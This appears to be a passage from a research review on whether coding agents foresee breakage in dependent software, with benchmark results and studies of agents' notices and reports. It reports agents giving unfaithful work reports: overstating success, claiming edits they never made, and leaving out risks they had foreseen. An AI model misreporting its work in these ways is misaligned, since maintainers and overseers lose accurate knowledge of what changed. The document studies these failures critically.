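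The same researchers made the task more realistic in a larger study. Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2026), in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis*, open with an example much like Change C, in which a method starts to sort its results differently and its callers rely on the old order. Their tool, katIA, works in two steps:

1. A conventional program lists everything directly connected to the seed change, such as the methods that call it and the methods it calls.
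2. A language model reads that list, the seed change and the bug report behind it. It removes items that probably don't need editing and adds any that the program missed.

They tested it on 263 commits from 22 Java projects, again requiring exact names:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| With GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.7% | 19.8% | 15.8% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
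| With Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash, split among three agents | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

(Each figure is an average over commits, so F1 doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

With a single prompt, the best model raised F1 from 14.6% to 25.2%, mostly by removing irrelevant items. In the version in the last row, one agent gathered evidence about each item, another revised the list and a third formatted the answer. This version found more of the affected code than any other, but it still missed about two-thirds.

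The 29.1% result may not be the limit of what agents can do. All three models were cheap, and none could open the repository. Some of the correct answers were methods that didn't exist yet, so no search could have found them. Experts also disagree about the answers. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 commits, each pair agreed on an average of only 51% of the items that either had marked as affected. That overlap corresponds to an F1 of about 68%, so even a model as good as an expert would score far below 100%. The experts disagreed this much even though they were reading the finished commit, which the models had to predict.

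The models differed even more in consistency than in accuracy. Over three identical runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer for 262 of the 263 commits, Qwen3 Coder Plus for 110 and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57. A short list from a single run of an inconsistent model is therefore weak evidence that little will break. The three-agent version cost less than one US cent per commit, so an agent could afford to run it several times and combine the lists.

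An agent that can't see the dependents has no list of candidates to start from, so it can't predict that a specific function, such as `build_invoice` in somebody's payroll system, will fail. It can still describe the kind of code that will go wrong, such as code that takes the first entry as the base currency. This may be easier than giving exact names, but neither study tested it.

### Recognising work in other repositories

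*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a request affects more than one repository. Its 120 tasks come from real features and bug fixes that each needed edits in two or three repositories. The agent gets one request and a folder with all the repositories that need edits, usually along with some that don't. It solves the task only if hidden tests pass in every repository that needed edits.

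Wang and colleagues read the records of the failed runs and classified each one. In a "scope" failure, the agent either overlooked a necessary change or inspected a repository and wrongly decided it needed no changes.

| Model and agent product | Tasks solved | Scope failures, as a share of failed tasks | Scope failures, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex CLI | 42.5% | 37.7% | 21.7% |
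| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 37.5% | 21.3% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.0% | 25.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 32.5% | 30.9% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 26.7% | 30.7% | 22.5% |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 20.0% | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 10.8% | 37.4% | 33.3% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the fairest measure of recognition because the number of failed tasks varies so much. By this measure, agents recognised the necessary work more often than their low success rates suggest. The combination that solved the most tasks still overlooked work more often than Qwen 3.8 Max or Claude Opus 5 did.

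In one scope failure, the request covered a feature needed in three software kits from Sentry, which makes error-tracking tools. The Go, Python, and Ruby kits were all in the same folder. The agent said the target was the Go kit, read the Python kit for reference, and changed only the Go kit.

For every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most common failure was editing all the right repositories but still getting something wrong. In another Sentry task, the agent had to pass structured information about an error from one program to another. It used plain text at both ends and in its own tests, so the tests passed. This is discouraging for agents that rely on their own tests, because a test based on a mistaken idea of what the other program requires will pass when the code makes the same mistake.

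WideSWE also gives some evidence on how well agents avoid breakage, because it reruns tests that passed before the change and should still pass. Depending on the model and product, all of these tests kept passing in 84% to 96% of repositories. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best rate, but it often planned changes and never made them. The most successful combination of model and product broke at least one such test in about 9% of repositories. In one task, an agent connected Symfony, a PHP web framework, to a new internal function and let that function's errors through unchanged, although existing callers expected Symfony's own errors. Releasing that change would have been a behavioural break for anyone whose code handled Symfony's errors.

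*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule to select 171 tasks, nearly all involving two repositories. It tested every combination of old and new versions and kept a task only if the requested behaviour failed until all the repositories had been updated. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.48% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.63%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.29%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next about 45% and GLM-5.3 Flash about 44%.

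The most common cause of failure for all five models was inconsistency between the repositories, such as one side sending data in a format that the other couldn't read. This caused 44.2% of failures for GPT-6.1 Sol and 29.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The paper's abstract gives the 44.2% figure without saying that it applies only to GPT-6.1 Sol.

GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than the models in WideSWE, but its higher score doesn't measure progress because the two sets of tests used different tasks and agent products. Stronger models have appeared since then and would probably do better.

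### What this says about unseen dependents

In both benchmarks the agent can open the other repositories, and the request calls for work in more than one. An agent changing a library for its maintainer has neither advantage. If agents overlook a neighbouring folder in 13% to 33% of tasks that were about that folder, they probably overlook dependents they can't see even more often, at least when nobody asks about them. CrossSWE can't show how often agents overlook a repository, because it gives them exactly the repositories that need work. Chen, Shi and colleagues list this among its limitations.

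However, the success rates are a poor guide to how well agents could warn about affected dependents, because writing working code in every repository is much harder than giving a useful warning. One agent correctly added a setting to Sentry's PHP SDK but wrote the Symfony part so that it rejected an empty value, which the request explicitly allowed. The agent failed the task even though it had clearly identified that Symfony was affected.

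The closest evidence on hidden code comes from a second experiment in WideSWE. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol in Codex CLI on 89 of the tasks, one repository at a time, with the others hidden. The agent completed 32 tasks, compared with 36 when it could see all the repositories. With the others hidden, its success rate fell from 43% to 32% on features but rose from 34% to 45% on bug fixes. The share of repositories in which all the old tests kept passing fell from 89.6% to 85.4%. The separate runs used about three times as many model requests in total, so hiding the code wasn't the only difference.

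In a task from Ansible, an automation tool, one program had to read records that another stored. An agent that could see both programs used the right table and a field called `started_at`. An agent that could see only the first program made a reasonable but wrong guess, using a different table and a field called `started`.

The separate runs also suggest that when an agent has merely overlooked a repository, pointing it out is often enough for the agent to succeed. In the original runs, the agent left 20 of the failing repositories untouched, and it succeeded in 12 of these when given each one on its own. It had edited another 53 without success, and separate runs succeeded in only five of those. A registry or code search can point the agent to public dependents.

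### A test with hidden dependents

None of these studies hides a provider's dependents, lets an agent change the provider, and then checks its warnings against what actually broke. Such a test could work like this:

1. Researchers choose a provider, a real request from its history, and a set of dependents whose tests passed at the time. They keep the dependents on a separate machine.
2. The agent gets the provider's repository and the request. It makes the change and writes whatever notice it would normally give the maintainer. The researchers save both.
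3. Only then do they ask the agent directly which outside code could fail, how it would fail and how likely that is.
4. They run the dependents' tests with the old and new versions, and compare what the provider returns to each dependent.
5. People who don't know which agent they are judging group the failures by cause and match them with the agent's predictions.

The third step separates what the agent failed to foresee from what it foresaw and left out. Suppose the changes in 100 tasks cause 40 separate breaks, with these invented results:

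| What the agent did | Breaks |
|---|---|
| Mentioned the break in its notice | 12 |
| Described it only when asked | 16 |
| Never foresaw it | 12 |

The agent identifies 30% of breakages in its notices and 70% when asked. A team could probably get most of the additional 40% into the notices by adding one line to the agent's instructions. Catching the 30% that the agent misses even when asked would require better analysis or access to dependents.

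The scoring has to rule out two easy ways to get a high score. An agent that changes nothing will break nothing, so a result should count only if the change passes the tests for the original request. An agent could also end every notice with "this may affect downstream users" and never be marked as missing a break, so a warning should count only if it describes the changed behaviour well enough for a dependent's maintainer to search for the affected code.

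A warning can be correct even if no dependent in the sample fails. To check such a warning, researchers can write a short program that relies on the old behaviour and run it with both versions. If the program works with the old version and fails with the new one, the agent has found a real breaking change that didn't affect the sample. Otherwise it has raised a false alarm. Researchers should report precision both with and without counting these unobserved breaks as correct, because a maintainer choosing a version number needs to know about every breaking change, while one deciding whether to delay a release cares more about the changes that break existing dependents.

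The probabilities from step 3 would also provide the evidence that the "Confidence Trap" lacks. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the break happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a break an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the break happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An agent that always gives 50% scores 0.25, so any agent with useful self-knowledge should score lower than that.

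Each task should run in four versions: with the dependents hidden, with only their names, with their code to read, and with their tests to run. The differences would show how much each kind of access helps agents foresee breakage. If names alone brought most of the benefit, for example, giving agents a registry lookup would make more sense than building a small version of Crater to run dependents' tests.

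The requests should also vary. Some, such as a request for clearer names, should make an avoidable break likely. Others should require a break, and some should be harmless, to test whether the agent raises false alarms. With 40 breaks, a recall of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 160 breaks, so the researchers should choose many requests likely to cause one.

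Well-known public dependents are also a problem because a model may remember their code from training. Researchers can reduce this risk by using dependents published after training ended or by writing new ones.

CrossSWE offers a starting point, with environments in which all the repositories for a task already build together. It also runs the new version of one repository with the old version of the other. But it uses the tests for the requested behaviour, which fail before any change, so the results don't show whether the new provider broke the old dependent. Running the dependent's existing tests in the same environments would show this.

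## Whether agents' notices are accurate and whether people act on them

An agent that foresees what Change B will break still has to tell somebody that strict parsing is now the default. The notice protects a dependent only if it is true, covers the effect that matters, reaches the dependent's maintainer and leads that person to act. If each of these four conditions were met 80% of the time, independently of the others, notices would protect about 41% of the dependents at risk (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

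Apparently nobody has measured whether agents' notices about dependents are accurate or whether people act on them. The nearest evidence comes from studies of agents' work reports and pull request descriptions, and of how people write and use release notes.

### False claims in work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) define unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims about an agent's own actions and results. They sampled conversations between developers and agents, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the log of what the agent had done. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log supported. The lack of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

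Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The developers all worked in public repositories and had opted into a logging tool, so the rate could differ elsewhere.

To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork, so the pull request never received the changes.

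In another case, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every result. The page, which called the service, still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect on it. An agent makes the same kind of claim, about how a change affects a caller, whenever it writes that existing callers are unaffected.

In 56 of the 339 claims, the agent treated a real edit or a limited check as proof of something broader. An agent would make the same mistake in a notice for Change B if it called dependents compatible because they passed tests that never included a malformed line. Reviewers could easily miss this mistake. The users in these conversations could refresh a page or restart a server and see that the agent was wrong, but a maintainer has no such quick check for software in other people's repositories.

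An automatic check can catch many false claims before anyone relies on them. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a report and the log behind it and has the model check each claim against the log. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, while the same model scored 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.7% for the simple request, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful.

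For a notice about dependents, such a check could catch an agent that says it tested twelve packages when the log records tests of only three. It would be less useful for a claim that no private application relies on the old order of the rates, because the log may contain no evidence either way. The evaluation left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle.

### What the reports leave out

An agent can avoid false claims by saying very little. Yang and colleagues warn that scoring reports only on the absence of false claims would reward agents for leaving things out.

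Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured omission with a method called CtxGap. They had agents work on 37 real issues from Python projects in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model extracted facts from the full log, such as failed attempts and known risks, and wrote questions about them. A model then answered the same 4,799 questions from different material:

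| What the reader could see | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full log, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

When asked directly, the agents scored 93.6%, so they usually had the information but hadn't reported it. Readers of the reports scored 34.8 points lower than readers of the full log, even after 30 fixes that passed hidden tests and after the request to assess risk.

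One omission concerned other people's code. An agent was changing Django, a web framework whose users can write their own class for user accounts. It worked out that some of these classes would lack a method that the new code called. On a site with such a class, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent's reports didn't convey what would trigger the error, so its supervisor would not have learned about a break that the agent had foreseen.

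The gap was 40.7 points across all questions, many of which were about details a maintainer could do without, such as what each temporary test script did. It was nearly as large, at 36.1 points, on 125 questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervision. The tasks weren't a random sample, and the main experiment used a single model, Tencent's HY4-preview, so other agents may omit more or less.

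Vague mentions were more common than complete silence. Two people examined a sample of the missing information and estimated that the reports mentioned 55% to 59% of it, but in too little detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention to a report, the equivalent of an agent's notice that says "this may affect downstream users", didn't help readers. Adding the supporting evidence raised their scores by 18.9 points more than a bare mention did.

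Xu and colleagues also tested whether restoring a missing fact would change a supervisor's decisions. A model played the supervisor and wrote the agent's next instructions. Adding a missing fact changed those instructions 18.9 percentage points more often than adding a fact the supervisor could already have learned from the reports, but there was only limited evidence that the new instructions used the added fact. The experiment suggests that omissions matter, but not that a human maintainer would have prevented any harm.

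Asking for specific kinds of information helped much more than asking for a summary. On facts classed as impossible to infer, adding an ordinary summary to the reports raised the score from 1.7% to 3.1%, while a structured summary raised it to 28.1% and one that targeted the kinds of fact agents usually omit raised it to 60.2%. But the targeted summary was more than three times as long as the ordinary one, and a version of it about as long as the ordinary one reached only 11.0%. A team that wants complete notices therefore has to decide which facts are worth the reader's time.

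### Why descriptions can match the code and still mislead

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) seems to contradict these results. It compared the descriptions of 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 5,081 human ones with their code changes. The agents' descriptions matched the changes slightly better on every measure. With CodeBERT, a model that represents text and code as lists of numbers, the average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people.

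These scores measure how closely a description resembles the changed code, so a description can score well and still omit or misstate the consequences of the edit. For example, "Replace the parser in `load_rates` with a faster one" would closely resemble the code in Change C without mentioning that the rates now come back in alphabetical order. Adding "existing callers are unaffected" would make the description false, but it would probably still resemble the code. The comparison also can't show whether a description covers effects on dependents, because those effects aren't in the changed lines.

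Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They tested automatic measures against 600 pull requests labeled by hand. A similarity score from a different model than CodeBERT had an F1 of only 15.0%. Simple rules, such as checking whether a description that mentions tests comes with any changes to test files, reached 63.0%.

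Those rules flagged 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests for descriptions that clearly didn't match the code. This is far below the 37.24% for work reports because it counts only serious mismatches, while the work-report figure counts any report with at least one unsupported claim. The rules also missed 45% of the serious mismatches in the labelled sample.

People then sorted 432 flawed descriptions by type. The most common flaw, at 45.4%, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made, and 22.0% understated the scope of the change. For refactoring, understated scope was the most common flaw (40.5%). This is bad for dependents, because agents' refactoring patches also contained potential interface breaks more often than people's did.

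Projects accepted only 28.3% of the pull requests with seriously mismatched descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests and had only 3.4% of those accepted. Many of them may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from their figures are about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the rest. Maintainers may have been warier of other agents' mismatched pull requests, but they still merged most of them.

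### From the pull request to the dependents

Even a perfect pull request description seldom reaches anyone beyond the maintainer, including the developers of dependent projects. Those developers are more likely to see the release notes, often because an update bot includes them in the pull request that proposes the new version. Whether the notes mention a breaking change depends on the maintainer, and studies have found widely different rates of disclosure.

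At the high end, Kong et al. (2024), in *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, ran popular projects' old tests on new code and found 173 commits that broke those tests, 165 of which the developers had documented somewhere. At the low end, Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann (2026), in *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases*, searched each release's notes for the names of modules (importable code files or folders) that the release removed. They also cite Du and Ma's study of breaking changes in 45 Python packages.

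| Study | What broke | Where documentation counted | Share documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong et al. | 173 npm commits that failed the project's old tests | Commit messages, changelogs, issues and pull requests | 95.4% |
| Venturini and colleagues | 64 npm breaks that made a client fail | Issues, pull requests and changelogs, including later ones | 78.1% |
| Du and Ma | 405 API changes in Python packages | Changelogs | 71.9% |
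| Modrzejewski and colleagues | 1,211 removals from Python audio packages | The module's name in that release's own notes | 8.9%, or about 4.3% after a hand check |

Most of the disagreement comes from the third column. The first row counts commit messages as documentation, but few maintainers of dependents will read them. The breaks in that row had also failed the project's own tests, so the developers probably knew about them. In the second row, the documentation often appeared only after somebody had complained. Only 23 of the 64 breaks (36%) were in a changelog when the provider introduced them, and that share is the best guide to how often maintainers could have read a warning before their dependent broke.

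The last row probably overstates the problem, because notes can announce a removal without naming the module, and some removals will have broken no one's code. When three language models looked for an announcement in any wording, they found one for 30.1% of the removals, though nobody has checked that figure against human readers' judgments. But one release of Coqui TTS, a speech library, moved several modules without keeping the old import paths, and none of the eight entries in its notes mentioned the move.

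Agents could improve these notes by writing more specific pull request titles. GitHub can generate release notes by listing the pull requests merged since the last release, and 33 of the 54 audio repositories with notes had published at least some entries as bare titles or similar one-line references. For those entries, the title may be the only part of the agent's notice that dependents see. For Change B, they could learn what to check from "`load_rates` now raises an error on malformed lines", but not from "Improve parser validation".

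Release notes that mention a breaking change may still not explain how to deal with it. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) found 22 explicit notices of a breaking change in the release notes of security fixes, but only nine statements of what dependents had to do. *How Do Developers Use Migration Guides?* (Monno, Shimari and colleagues, 2026) found that 93 of 101 Java libraries with known breaking changes published release notes, but only 28 had a separate migration guide.

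Transitive dependents are harder still to reach, because their maintainers have little reason to follow the provider's releases.

### Whether people act on notices and update requests

The number of times developers cite documentation is a poor measure of how many read it. Monno and colleagues searched GitHub for pull requests linking to the migration guide for Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, and found 64 over ten years. Bots had posted 16 of the links. Far more people must have used the guide without linking to it. Of the 40 pull requests they studied closely, 17 didn't update Log4j, which suggests that developers also need a guide after the upgrade.

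The evidence on update requests is better. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, in which projects that received automated update requests updated 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools. But the projects that received requests merged only about a third of them. Developers' main worries were breaking changes, the difficulty of understanding what an update would do, and the work of migrating. A good notice could help with all three.

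Too many requests can make people stop paying attention. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that developers who adopted Dependabot often became overwhelmed, then reduced its activity or dropped it. In 336 projects, developers set it to check for updates less often. Maintainers' approval fatigue is the same problem, but here the provider's agent can't reduce the total number of notices, because a dependent with 200 dependencies gets notices from all of them.

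People ignore bots in some communities but not in others. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) studied nf-core, a community that maintains shared data-analysis workflows. nf-core merged 98.46% of pull requests from the bot Renovate, 72.13% from the bot Dependabot and 96.93% from people. The two bots may have proposed different kinds of update, so the gap between them doesn't show that one writes better requests. Because communities differ in how they treat bots, a merge rate from one is a poor guide to the rate in another.

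Security fixes show how people respond to serious warnings. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) traced 1,677 cases in which a Java project adopted a release that fixed a known vulnerability. In 85.3% of them, the project adopted the fix only after the vulnerability appeared in the US government's public database, a median of 88.1 days later. Only 12 of 171 sampled pull requests and issues related to these fixes mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects seem to have received the fix through a routine update rather than because somebody had read the warning.

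Routine updates also seemed to speed up adoption of the fix. Projects that used Dependabot's regular version updates adopted the fixed release after a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot. The projects with regular updates may simply have been better maintained. The study covers only projects that eventually adopted the fix, so it doesn't measure how many never did.

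If a published vulnerability rarely prompts an update, a changelog entry about the order of exchange rates will probably do no better. The update request is a more promising place for the warning, because someone has to decide whether to merge it, unless the project merges updates automatically. A correction to the notes a month after release will come too late for a project that takes new versions, including breaking changes, within ten days.

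### A trial of structured notices

A test with hidden dependents could show whether agents' notices are true and complete. Finding out whether notices prevent failures requires a trial with real maintainers.

Researchers could choose a few dozen library releases with known breaking changes and recruit dependents that already receive update requests from a bot. For each release, they would randomly divide the dependents into two groups. One would get the update request with the usual release notes, and the other would get the same request with a structured notice that gives the old and new behaviour, the code to search for and the edit to make. Since both groups would receive the same new version, the notice would account for any difference in failures beyond chance.

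The main result would be the share of dependents that merge the update and then fail. If 8% fail with ordinary notes and structured notices cut that to 4%, the trial would need about 550 dependents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should count refused updates separately, because a notice can also prevent failures by scaring people away from updating. They should also include some harmless releases to measure how much time people waste on the notices.

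To catch silent failures, researchers would also have to compare each dependent's results before and after the update and ask its maintainer about any difference.

Maintainers who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than usual, so the measured benefit could be too high. The researchers should record whether a person or an agent handled each request, because a notice that works for people may not reach an agent.
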